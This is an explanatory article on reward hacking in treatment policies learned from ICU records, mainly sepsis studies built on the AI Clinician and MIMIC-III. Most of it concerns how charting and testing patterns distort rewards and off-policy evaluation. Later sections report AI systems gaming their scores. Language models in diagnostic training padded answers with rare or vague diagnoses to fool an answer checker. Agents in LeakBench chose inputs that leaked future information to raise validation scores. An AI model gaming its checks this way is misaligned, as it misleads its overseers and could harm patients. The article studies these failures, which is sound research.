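# Reward hacking in learned treatment policies: exploiting patterns of record-keeping instead of patient physiology

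## How a treatment policy is learned from hospital records

A treatment policy is a rule that selects a treatment based on what a doctor knows about a patient, such as a dose based on blood pressure and the amount of fluid already given. Clinical guidelines contain many such rules. Over the past decade, researchers have also computed them by applying reinforcement learning, a family of methods for choosing sequences of actions that maximize a total score, to the records of past patients. The score is a proxy for recovery. A policy can raise it by choosing treatments that help patients, but also by exploiting patterns in how the records were produced, such as which tests doctors ordered, where a time window ends, or when data collection stopped. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured score in a way that does not serve its intended purpose. The resulting policy may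 score very well but fail to help patients, or even harm them.

Most of the evidence comes from intensive care units (ICUs), especially from sepsis treatment. Much of that work copies or responds to one system, the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

### Sepsis and its records

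Sepsis is organ dysfunction that occurs when the body's response to an infection injures its own tissues. Antibiotics treat the infection. The contested decisions are about supporting the circulation with two treatments: intravenous fluids, essentially sterile salt water, which maintain blood volume, and vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. By the consensus definition, restated in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026), a patient in septic shock needs vasopressors to keep mean arterial pressure at 65 mmHg or more, and has a blood lactate above 2 mmol/L despite adequate fluid. Lactate tends to rise when tissues run short of oxygen. Too little treatment deprives the organs of blood, while too much fluid collects in the tissues and damages them. After decades of trials,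 doctors still disagree about when to start vasopressors and how to balance them against fluids, which is much of the reason for studying old records.

Those records are electronic health records (EHRs), which contain age and sex, vital signs, laboratory results, drug orders, infusion rates, urine output, free-text notes and diagnosis codes. Staff keep them for treatment and billing, not as part of a designed experiment, and record different measurements at different intervals. A bedside monitor measures heart rate continuously, but a nurse may chart only one value an hour. A lactate result exists only if a clinician ordered the test, and clinicians order tests when they are worried. The gaps therefore partly reflect clinical judgement, and a blank cell may mean that the patient looked well or that the shift was busy.

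Hospitals also differ in what they write down. The AI Clinician's developers tested it on the commercial eICU Research Institute database (eRI), which held records from 459 American ICUs. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a reply to critics, reports more than 10,000 different free-text labels for prescriptions of norepinephrine alone. Many hospitals had stored vital signs, laboratory values and prescriptions but not the running rate of the infusion pumps, which made their data useless for a study of dosing. The team discarded 331 of the 459 ICUs.

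The training data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It covers more than forty thousand patients between 2001 and 2012, and researchers can get access by taking a course in data protection and signing an agreement. Treatments are charted often, with about 20 fluid entries and 31 vasopressor entries per patient per day. Most of the research on learned sepsis policies uses MIMIC-III or its successor, MIMIC-IV, and therefore depends on how one hospital charts its patients.

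### The patient as a decision process

Reinforcement learning requires the course of an illness to be represented as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) writes an MDP as a tuple $(S, A, r, \gamma, P)$, where $S$ is a set of states, $A$ is a set of actions, $r$ is a reward, $\gamma$ is a discount factor and $P$ is a table of transition probabilities.

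A state summarises the patient at one moment. The AI Clinician's developers cut each stay into 4-hour windows and described each window by 48 variables, averaging some, such as heart rate, and adding up others, such as urine output. A clustering algorithm, k-means, then sorted the windows into 750 groups of similar windows, and each window's group number became its state. Two further states, for survival and death, end the process.

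A stay contributes at most 20 four-hour windows. The published paper gives a span from 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, which would make 18 windows. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the system from its released code for *Trajectory Inspection* and noticed that the code uses 28 and 52 hours instead. The original study dates onset from the first antibiotic or the first sample sent for culture, whichever came earlier, provided that the other followed within a fixed number of hours. Onset therefore depends on when doctors order treatment and tests, so a doctor who suspects infection late shifts the patient's whole timeline.

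Each action is a combination of doses of the two treatments. The developers allowed five levels for each treatment, none and the four quartiles of the doses that clinicians had given, which makes 25 combinations. The top fluid level starts at about 530 mL in four hours.

Transitions describe how patients change. Write $C(s,a,s')$ for the number of times in the records that a patient in state $s$ received action $a$ and was in state $s'$ one window later, and $C(s,a)$ for the number of times that action occurred in that state at all. The estimated probability is simply

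$$\hat P(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{C(s,a,s')}{C(s,a)}.$$

With 750 states and 25 actions, many of these counts are tiny. The AI Clinician ignored transitions seen fewer than five times. In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) turned the same kind of model into a public test bed for algorithms. They trusted the estimate for an action in a state only if the action occurred there at least 20 times.

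The reward $r$ is zero in every window until the last. It is then +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to the ICU and −100 if not. What the policy is to maximise is the return, the discounted sum of rewards over the stay,

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. At the AI Clinician's value of 0.99 the effect is slight. The developers chose long-term survival over something quicker, such as blood pressure, because trials had shown that treatments which improve the short-term numbers can worsen survival. The price is that a single number at the end has to account for up to twenty decisions.

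This approach assumes the Markov property, meaning that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The state must therefore include everything that matters in the patient's history, and no statistical test can confirm that it does. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, showed how much the learned policy depends on how the states are defined. They clustered sepsis patients into 100 states, learned a policy, then repeated the clustering four times from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26 per cent of treatment choices, and with 200 clusters agreement fell to 14 per cent. Choudhary and colleagues, however, built 30 versions of their model with different random seeds and found no significant difference in the models' properties. Both results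 can be right, because overall survival in a model may hold steady while the dose for a particular patient varies. The first result is more worrying for anyone planning to treat individual patients.

Once the process is defined, a standard algorithm can learn the policy. The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return from giving treatment $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy, computes its action values, switches to the action with the highest value in each state, and repeats the last two steps until the policy stops changing.

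### Learning without trying

Reinforcement learning became known for its success in games and simulators, where the program can try a move and see what happens. If it overrates a move, it plays the move, loses, and lowers its estimate. Offline reinforcement learning cannot correct its estimates this way because it learns from a fixed set of records. In hospital records, the actions are the ones clinicians chose, and their pattern of choices is called the behaviour policy. If clinicians never gave a certain dose to a certain kind of patient, the records cannot show what would have followed. Riachi and colleagues identify this lack of exploration as the key difference and describe a known consequence, which is that the algorithm tends to overestimate the return of actions missing from the data. Because it then picks the action with the highest estimate, it tends to pick these overestimated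 actions.

The usual defence is to restrict the policy to actions that clinicians took reasonably often, and the AI Clinician does this. Komorowski and colleagues reported in their reply to critics that clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5 per cent of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237 states, nearly a third, clinicians had chosen it 5 per cent of the time or less.

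The team built 500 models from different random selections of the MIMIC-III data and kept the one with the best lower confidence bound on its estimated value. They then scored it on 79,073 admissions from 128 hospitals in eRI. Because eRI lacked 90-day survival, they used survival to hospital discharge instead. They reported a median value of 56.9 for the clinicians' treatment and 84.5 for the AI policy. Ignoring the discount, a value $v$ on this scale corresponds to a mortality of $(100 - v)/200$, so 84.5 would mean that fewer than 8 patients in 100 died, and including the discount makes the implied mortality lower still. Actual hospital mortality in those units was 16.4 per cent. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians gave, and would have had patients on vasopressors 30 per cent of the time instead of 17. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual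 doses matched the recommended ones.

By 2019, under criticism, the developers were stressing that this was a proof of concept, evaluated only on past data and far from ready for use as a medical device. They conceded that the four-hour time step was "quite coarse" and called it a first compromise between the data available and the speed at which patients change. Sun and Tang report in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* that most later studies have kept it.

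### Scoring a policy that nobody has used

The most direct test of a policy is to treat patients with it, but an untested policy may be dangerous, and no ethics committee will let doctors follow one without some reason to think it at least as good as current practice. Few policies are tested on patients. *Does Reinforcement Learning Improve Outcomes for Critically Ill Patients?* (Otten, Jagesar and colleagues) reviewed 36 papers published up to March 2022, all of which reported policies that outperformed clinicians, but only on retrospective data. Randomized trials are also scarce in the wider field. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) searched for trials up to November 2025 and found ten, only five of which tested AI systems of any kind.

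Work on insulin dosing has gone further, probably because blood glucose responds within hours and is easy to measure. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* describes a trial of a learned insulin policy, without a control group, in which the mean daily glucose of 16 patients fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L.

The evidence for nearly every other policy comes from off-policy evaluation, which uses records generated under the clinicians' behaviour policy $\pi_b$ to estimate how well a new policy $\pi_e$ would do. Off-policy evaluation methods fall into two main families.

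Importance sampling keeps the real patients and their real outcomes and changes how much each of them counts. Patient $n$, with return $G_n$, gets a weight equal to the probability of the treatments received under the new policy, divided by their probability under the clinicians' policy:

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n G_n, \qquad w_n = \prod_{t=0}^{T_n} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)} .$$

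The ratios multiply over the stay, so the weights quickly become extreme. A policy that always recommends one dose gives zero weight to any patient who ever received a different one. To avoid this, the AI Clinician's developers softened their policy for the evaluation so that it took the recommended action 99 per cent of the time. Suppose clinicians give the recommended dose to a fifth of the patients in some state. A patient who got it has a ratio of 0.99/0.2, or about 5, for that window. A second patient got a different dose, which half the patients in that state receive. If the remaining 1 per cent is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, this patient's ratio is about 0.0008, so one disagreement in one window makes the second patient count about six thousand times less than the first.

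With enough data, and with the clinicians' probabilities known, ordinary importance sampling gives the right answer on average. In practice it swings wildly. On sepsis data Gottesman and colleagues got estimates that varied by many orders of magnitude more than the possible range of −100 to +100. The weighted version divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients,

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_{n} w_n G_n}{\sum_{n} w_n},$$

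which keeps the estimate inside the range of outcomes that actually occurred, at the cost of some bias. The AI Clinician's 84.5 is an estimate of this type. Neither version creates information, and if a few dozen patients carry most of the weight then the effective sample size is a few dozen, however many thousands are in the database.

Fitted Q-evaluation, the main example of the second family, predicts outcomes instead of reweighting them. It estimates the action values of the new policy by repeated regression. Each record supplies a state $s$, the action $a$ that the clinicians took, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, and round $k+1$ looks for the function $f$ that solves

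$$Q_{k+1} = \arg\min_{f} \sum_{(s,a,r,s')} \Big( f(s,a) - \big[\, r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi_e(a' \mid s')\, Q_k(s',a') \big] \Big)^2 .$$

The target, in square brackets, is the reward received now plus the discounted value of following the new policy from the next state. If the stay ends at that step, the target is the reward alone. The first round starts from $Q_0 = 0$, so in the sepsis problem it provides information only about final windows, where the ±100 reward is given. Each later round carries that information one window further back, until the values settle. The new policy's estimated value is the average of these values over the patients' first states, with actions drawn from that policy.

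This method uses every window, including those from patients whose treatment differed from the new policy, so its estimate varies much less from sample to sample. But the target requires $Q_k(s',a')$ at the dose the new policy would give, and where clinicians rarely gave that dose, the value is an extrapolation. Some estimators, known as doubly robust, combine the two approaches. *EHR-MPC* (2026), a study that plans sepsis treatment inside a learned simulation of the patient, makes a related comparison between weighted importance sampling and simulated outcomes. It treats neither as sufficient alone and counts agreement between them as stronger evidence. Agreement does strengthen the evidence, but only up to a point, because both methods start from the same processed table and a distortion in that table can affect both.

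### From bedside to policy

That table comes at the end of a long series of steps, which an invented example can illustrate. At 2:10 a.m., a patient's blood pressure falls. A nurse increases the norepinephrine, and by 3:00 the pressure has recovered.

The nurse has no time to enter the new rate until half past two, and charts the patient's blood pressure more often than usual for the rest of the night because the patient now seems unstable. A doctor orders a lactate test. The database will list the result under the time the blood was drawn, although nobody on the ward saw it until later.

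Years later, a researcher extracts the stay with a query written to match the hospital's name for norepinephrine, identify whether the patient had sepsis and set the hour it began. Small choices at this step can change which admissions are included. The original AI Clinician study drew 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, but Ji and colleagues got 20,090 using the released code and the same version of the database. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) complain that health care still has no standard pipeline for this kind of work.

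Windowing then combines the hours from midnight to 4 a.m. into one row, which holds the average blood pressure and the highest vasopressor dose. The row covers the fall in blood pressure, the treatment and the recovery, but doesn't preserve their order. When no one repeats a test, the code copies the last value forward, up to a time limit.

During learning, the clustering algorithm treats copied values like new measurements, and it can assign two patients in the same physical condition to different states because one had more blood tests. Evaluation uses the same states, the clinicians' probabilities computed from them, and an outcome assigned at the point where the record ends. Information about the recording process enters at every step, mixed with information about the patient, and neither the learning algorithm nor the evaluation formulas can separate the two.

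## What it means to exploit the record instead of treating the patient

Every policy learned from hospital data depends on the record, so this dependence is not in itself a fault. A formal definition of reward hacking separates harmful dependence from harmless, though several related failures look much like reward hacking.

### Two rewards that disagree

The definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under the true reward, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

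$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

The policy $\pi$ scores higher than another policy under the proxy but lower under the true reward. For example, a cleaning robot's owner wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen cleaned and values all three equally. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer those two. If it earns reward for the attic and the bedroom, omitting the kitchen from the reward does no harm, because no choice of rooms is then strictly better than another by the proxy and strictly worse for the owner.

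Skalse and colleagues proved that on the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every pair of policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. For a finite set of policies, there is nearly always an unhackable proxy that meets neither condition. The AI Clinician's deterministic policies form a finite set, though a very large one, since 25 actions in each of 750 states give 25^750 policies. The theorem shows that an unhackable proxy exists for that set, but it gives no reason to think that 90-day survival, coded as ±100, is one.

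Since almost any proxy in medicine is hackable in this sense, the definition makes a poor alarm. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call it too restrictive and measure hacking against a base policy instead. They count a proxy as reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs if the policy $\pi^*$ that maximizes this proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy did:

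$$J_1(\pi^*) < J_1(\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

For hospital records, the natural base policy is the clinicians' behaviour policy, so the test is whether patients would be worse off under the learned policy than under their doctors. In simulators, including one for blood glucose control, Laidlaw and colleagues found that proxy and true reward were correlated under the base policy, but the correlation broke down once an algorithm optimized the proxy, and the true reward fell below its level under the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same threshold to prove that its repaired rewards are not hackable, which could not realistically be proved under the stricter definition.

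Neither definition mentions intent or why the two rewards disagree. In the cases relevant here, they disagree because of the recording process.

### Two drugs and one blood test

An invented example shows how. After drug A, 30 per cent of patients have an abnormal blood result. After drug B, 40 per cent do. Doctors test 90 per cent of the patients on A, perhaps because a protocol requires it, but only 30 per cent of those on B, and whether they test a patient does not depend on what the result would be. A researcher sets a reward of −1 for each recorded abnormality. The average reward per patient is

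$$\text{A: } -0.30 \times 0.90 = -0.27, \qquad \text{B: } -0.40 \times 0.30 = -0.12.$$

Among 1,000 patients on drug A, 300 have the abnormality and the database lists 270 of them. Among 1,000 on drug B, 400 have it but the database lists only 120. The learner picks B, the worse drug, because the database lists fewer cases for it.

The true rewards are −0.30 and −0.40, so the example meets the definition of Skalse and colleagues. It can also meet the other definition if clinicians give each drug to half their patients. Across patients, recorded abnormalities then correlate with real ones at about 0.67, which would look respectable in a validation study. The clinicians' average true reward is −0.35, while the learned policy, which always gives B, gets −0.40.

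More data won't help, because −0.12 is the correct average of the wrong quantity, and a larger sample only estimates it more precisely. A smaller gap in testing rates than the example's would also reverse the ranking. If doctors test 30 per cent of the patients on B, the ranking reverses once they test more than 40 per cent of those on A.

Dividing by the number of patients tested corrects this, giving −0.30 and −0.40 again, but only because testing here does not depend on the result. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) studies the harder case, in which it does, using data on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. The reward comes from SOFA, a score of organ failure that relies partly on laboratory tests. The researchers removed between 20 and 80 per cent of the rewards and made low rewards more likely to go missing, reasoning that doctors may order fewer tests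 for patients who are deteriorating. An average over the remaining rewards would then make the treatment look better than it was.

Research on preventing blood clots offers a case similar to the two-drug example. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, a systematic review, compares cohorts that differed in how thoroughly they checked for clots in the veins. Where doctors investigated only on clinical grounds, 5.5 per cent of patients had a recorded clot. One cohort that scheduled an ultrasound scan on day 7 recorded 15.1 per cent, and one that scanned twice a week recorded 20.7 per cent. These were different patients, and each of the higher figures comes from a single cohort, so scanning may not explain the whole gap, but the reviewers think it is probably a major cause. A reward of −1 per recorded clot would favour whichever treatment goes with fewer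 scans. Which count best reflects the harm that matters is also unclear, because routine scanning finds more clots in the deep veins without reducing the number that reach the lungs.

### Record boundaries

In the two-drug example, the harm comes from the division between tested and untested patients. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a division arises. Let $Z^*$ be the patient's complete physiological state, $S^*$ the clinician's intention to order a test, and $C$ an event that comes before the sample, such as death, discharge or a switch to comfort care. The test takes place if $S = S^*(1-C)$ equals 1, and only then is there a recorded value $V$. The hospital influences the record through both the kind of patients it admits and the way its staff practise.

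A patient's blood contains lactate whether or not anyone measures it, but the record has a value only if someone does. Shahin and colleagues call the missing value "structurally undefined", to distinguish it from one that a laboratory produced and somebody lost. Most algorithms need a number in every cell, so analysts put one in. In the paper's illustration, two patients have lactates of 4.2 and 1.1, and two untested patients get −1. Any algorithm that separates −1 from the positive numbers has separated patients by whether their doctors ordered the test.

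A record boundary is a dividing line in the data that comes from the recording process and not from the patient. A line is a record boundary if the patient's data can cross it while the patient's body and treatment stay fixed, and only what the staff order, when they chart it, or how a programmer later processes it changes. The line between −1 and 1.1 is a record boundary. So is the edge of a four-hour window, because a dose change charted at 3:58 lands in a different row from the same change charted at 4:02. An arterial pressure of 65 mmHg is not, since crossing it takes a change in the circulation, although the minute at which a nurse charts the pressure can still affect which side the recorded value falls on. The literature has no established term for these lines, though "spurious data demarcation" describes the same thing.

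"Spurious" would be a slightly misleading word here. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) uses it only for input features that predict the answer without a meaningful connection to the process that generates the data, such as a hospital tag on the image when a model predicts a patient's age from a hand X-ray. A missing lactate measurement does have such a connection, because often a doctor looked at the patient and saw no need for the test. Its absence can therefore predict survival well, a pattern called informative missingness, but it is a poor guide to treatment because skipping the test did not make the patient well.

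The thought experiment is about causes, which records alone may not reveal. One way to look for record boundaries is to compare hospitals, assuming that biology stays the same while charting habits differ. Shahin and colleagues prove that such comparisons can refute a set of assumptions but cannot establish that a pattern is biological. In their worked example, patients with the same summary in the data have outcomes 9.6 percentage points apart at two hospitals, even though the biology is identical. Agreement between hospitals is not conclusive either. Testing every patient removes the line between tested and untested, which is a reason to prefer routine measurements where they exist.

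### Neighbouring failures

Confounding by indication is the oldest of these problems. Doctors give vasopressors to the patients in the worst shock, and those patients die more often, so a crude comparison makes vasopressors look deadly. The error comes from who received the treatment, rather than from who received the test as in the two-drug example. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a paper on chronic disease by company researchers, lists confounding with severity among the standing difficulties of learning treatments from records. The usual answer is to include severity in the patient state, which helps to the extent that the record captures it.

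In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that predicts the target in the available data but not elsewhere. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) mentions surgical skin markings as one example. Doctors mark lesions that already worry them, so a classifier can recognize a dangerous mole by the ink. This is a flaw in prediction, since the classifier doesn't choose treatments. If a treatment policy were then rewarded for lowering the classifier's score, it could exploit the flaw by removing the ink without treating the lesion.

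In imitation learning, where a model copies experts' decisions instead of maximizing a reward, the corresponding failure is causal confusion, in which the model relies on something that accompanied the experts' choices without causing them. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* gives a clinical example. When a dying patient moves to comfort care, doctors withdraw vasopressors while lactate is very high, and the study's data had no label for that decision. The researchers trained a sequence model to reproduce clinicians' doses from earlier states, doses and outcomes. They then replaced test patients' lactate values with fixed levels, from low to very high. As lactate rose, the model's treatment intensity dropped to about 15 per cent below its starting level before partly recovering, whereas guidelines call for more support. A second model,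 which was not given earlier doses, raised treatment by about 10 per cent.

The paper attributes the difference to comfort care. This is plausible but not proven, because the two models also differed in how they learned. The pattern fits imitation better than reward-seeking. Most patients died after doctors withdrew their treatment, so an algorithm that maximized survival would, if anything, have learned to avoid low doses at high lactate. The model that copied doctors still had a slightly better estimated value, 65.3 against 63.4.

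Model exploitation comes closest to the formal definition of reward hacking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) keeps the reward fixed and compares the true transition model with the learned one, calling the pair exploitable if the two models rank some pair of policies in opposite order. Suppose only six patients in severe shock received a lot of vasopressor and no fluid, and all six were in a milder state four hours later. A model built from counts gives that improvement a probability of 1, and a planning algorithm will recommend the combination for everyone in severe shock. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing such models, says that a policy planning in a learned model "will find and exploit exactly those unreliable transitions".

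*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking, but that some cases of reward hacking cannot be rewritten as model exploitation. When the reward depends only on the action and none of the policies being compared responds to the state, errors in the model's transitions cannot change how the policies rank, but two such rewards can still produce completely different rankings. Transition errors cannot affect the two-drug example either, because it involves a single decision and no later states.

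The paper also derives how far ahead one can safely plan with a wrong model. Scale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the true and the estimated distribution of next states. No pair of policies can then have their order reversed by more than $\varepsilon$ in both models, provided that the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

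$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

At the AI Clinician's discount factor of 0.99, the effective horizon is 100, and no policy can be worth more than 100. With $\delta = 0.01$, the smallest $\varepsilon$ that satisfies the condition is about 50, half the maximum value. Estimates from hospital counts are much rougher. If two next states are equally likely, a frequency based on 20 patients has a standard error of 0.11, and with $\delta = 0.1$ the smallest $\varepsilon$ rises to about 91. This is a worst case, and estimation errors should matter less in a sepsis stay with twenty windows and one final reward. Still, the theorem guarantees little about a policy learned from sparse records.

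### Hacking an answer checker

Most discussion of reward hacking in 2026 concerns language models, where the exploit looks different. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list possible diagnoses and request further examinations. A larger model checked whether the correct diagnosis was on the list. During training, models added rare diseases to the list for every case, which occasionally earned a reward, and the checker favoured vague diagnoses that would match many diseases. The researchers added a penalty for diagnoses that contradict the facts of the case, such as the patient's sex. They also had the checker compare each answer with diagnoses the original doctors had considered and rejected. An answer that matched most of these counted as too vague.

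In that setting, the model produces a new answer, the checker scores it, and training reinforces answers that score well. A reader can spot the exploit in the output, and a researcher can correct the checker and train again. A treatment policy learned offline gets no new scores, so it can exploit only patterns that were in the database before training began. These exploits are also harder to spot, because a recommendation of slightly less fluid looks like an ordinary treatment decision.

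### Can a policy hack if it never acts?

It sounds odd to accuse a policy of hacking when it has done nothing. The case for using the word runs as follows:

1. A policy hacks its reward if a search for higher proxy reward leads to it, and it is worse by the true reward than an available alternative.
2. A search of this kind needs candidate policies and a way to score them. It does not need anyone to carry them out.
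3. Offline reinforcement learning is such a search, with scores computed from stored records.
4. Those scores depend partly on the recording process, so a worse policy can get a higher one.
5. Offline learning can therefore produce a policy that hacks its reward before it has treated a single patient.

Skalse and colleagues support the claim that a search over policies is enough to produce reward hacking. They define optimization as any process that generates candidate policies and tends to move towards higher proxy reward, and they treat an agent's tampering with its own reward signal as a special case. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the problem statistically, as decision-making under a misspecified model. Someone estimates a reward from data, then chooses a policy to maximize the estimate, and the chosen policy moves into regions where the data were sparse.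 None of this requires the policy to act during training.

A more serious objection is that the word suggests intent. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses it "descriptively, without attributing intent", and its experiment shows why that is reasonable. Automated systems chose the inputs for models that predict death in hospital, and the options included length of stay and later procedures, which nobody knows at the time of prediction. A simple procedure with no language model, and nothing that could have a motive, chose these inputs because it keeps adding whichever input most improves the validation score. Two language-model agents, DeepSeek Flash and GPT-6 Astra, also chose them in all ten runs each. When the prompt told the agents to use only what was known at admission, neither chose them in any of ten runs. A chat run with Claude Fable 5.1 avoided them with and without that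 instruction.

Bao and colleagues distinguish a badly specified objective from disobedience to an explicit instruction. Only the former can apply to an offline treatment policy, because nobody gives it instructions. The formal definition doesn't limit "hacking" to disobedience, and the patient gets the wrong drug either way, but readers who want that limit will find the word too strong here.

An offline policy can suffer from poor data coverage or a misspecified reward, and more varied data would fix only the first problem. Laidlaw and colleagues regard offline learning as fundamentally different from their own subject because they attribute its trouble to poor coverage rather than a misspecified reward. Poor coverage is the problem when a policy recommends a dose no doctor ever gave. In the two-drug example, however, the learner would still choose B even if thousands of patients had received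 each drug.

Singh and colleagues make the strongest claim in the other direction, that an agent trained on a single reward at the end of a stay will exploit any shortcut in the data, including artefacts of how the data arose. They call this "the standard reward-hacking problem in offline RL". They offer it as an interpretation of earlier criticism of the AI Clinician and do not test it. Their account of what can happen is sound, but it does not establish how often it happens.

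### Is it only confounding?

A statistician may call all of this confounding, and that is often at least partly right. In the comfort-care case, an unrecorded decision affects both the dose and the outcome, which is confounding, and the paper on it describes the failure as reward misspecification under unobserved confounding. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, also draw reward hacking as a causal graph. In their graph, a feature such as answer length has a path to the predicted reward even though it doesn't make the answer better, and a language model trained on that reward can exploit the path.

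The two-drug example shows how this problem differs from confounding. If a coin flip decided which patients got A and which got B, there would be no confounding, but the averages would still be −0.27 and −0.12. A perfect trial would correctly show that B causes fewer recorded abnormalities, but this is an effect on the record. Adjusting for severity would change nothing, whereas testing everyone would solve the problem. Epidemiologists call this detection bias, and they could fairly point out that it is also an old problem.

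Reinforcement learning adds a bias by picking the treatment with the highest estimated value. Suppose that 25 doses are equally good and that the estimate for each is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The estimate for a dose chosen in advance is right on average, but the highest of the 25 estimates is about 10 points too high, because it is the one with the largest upward error. The algorithm picks the highest estimate in every state, and later estimates build on the inflated ones. Larger databases shrink random errors, but errors that come from test ordering or charting stay the same size, so with enough data they determine which dose the algorithm picks.

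A bias that would matter little in a comparison of two treatments can determine the whole recommendation when an algorithm searches through hundreds of states. This justifies a separate name for the combination of a distorted score and a search that maximizes it. Only evidence about a particular sepsis policy can show whether record-keeping distorts it more than ordinary confounding does.

### Four places where the record gets in

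A distortion can enter through the patient state, the reward, the transition model or the evaluation, and correcting it in one may not correct it in the others.

A policy can respond only to what is in the state, so an absent test or a carried-forward value that changes the state can change the dose. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* evaluates a policy designed to respond to missing data. The policy lowers both the fluid and the vasopressor dose by one level whenever the previous reward is unobserved, which the researchers consider a natural clinical reaction. Two patients in the same condition would get different doses if only one of them had complete laboratory results. Singh and colleagues warn that consequences of the action under evaluation can also contaminate the state.

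The problem in the two-drug example is the reward. Singh and colleagues recommend frequent intermediate rewards tied to disease mechanisms as the main defence against shortcuts. This advice has a drawback in intensive care. Hospitals rarely fail to record a death on the ward, but a reward based on laboratory values depends on who ordered the tests.

Distorted transitions can mislead a learner even if the reward is flawless. In the earlier example, drugs A and B were randomized in equal numbers. If half of the patients with the abnormality die and nobody else does, true mortality is 15 per cent on A and 20 per cent on B. Suppose the model has two intermediate states, "known abnormality" and "no known abnormality". The first contains 27 per cent of patients on A and 12 per cent of those on B, and their risk of death is 50 per cent. The second mixes healthy patients with untested sick ones,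 most of whom received B, and its average risk is 9.6 per cent. Because the model's predictions depend only on the current state, it applies this average to both drugs. It predicts a mortality of 20.5 per cent on A and 14.5 per cent on B, wrongly ranking B as safer even though every death in the data is recorded correctly.

Evaluation can catch this error or repeat it. Fitted Q-evaluation with the same two states gives the same wrong figures, while importance sampling, which uses each patient's recorded outcome, gives 15 and 20 per cent. If the outcome were the number of recorded abnormalities instead of death, importance sampling would also rank B higher. It can also overrate a policy by giving little or no weight to patients who died. Developers add to the search for high-scoring policies when they use an evaluation to choose among candidates. The AI Clinician's developers picked their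 policy from 500 candidates by a lower bound on its estimated value, so any distortion in that estimate influenced which one they published.

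## When the ordering of a test says more than its result

When the hospital records of an ICU stay are divided into four-hour windows, many cells in the resulting table are empty. Fleming, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2019), in *Missingness as Stability*, give two reasons. Some gaps occur because tests are scheduled less often than every four hours. Even if the staff never miss a test, one done every 24 hours fills one window in six, and one done every 6 hours fills two in three. Other gaps reflect a doctor's judgement. ICU doctors often order an erythrocyte sedimentation rate (ESR), a blood test for inflammation, because they suspect an infection, so a missing ESR may mean that nobody suspected one. *Prediction-based Inference in Electronic Health Record (EHR)-linked Biobanks with Clinically Informative Outcomes* (2026) gives the example of HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. Doctors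 order it mostly when they suspect diabetes, so patients with high values are more likely to have a result.

Gaps in test records also carry information about patients, because doctors test sick people more often. In *Hidden in plain sight* (2014), Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues studied the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Those with life-threatening disease had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients.

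### Copying old values forward

Researchers often fill in missing values by copying the last recorded value forward. Fleming and colleagues found that, among papers on reinforcement learning in health care that did this, few mentioned giving the algorithm any information about what had been missing.

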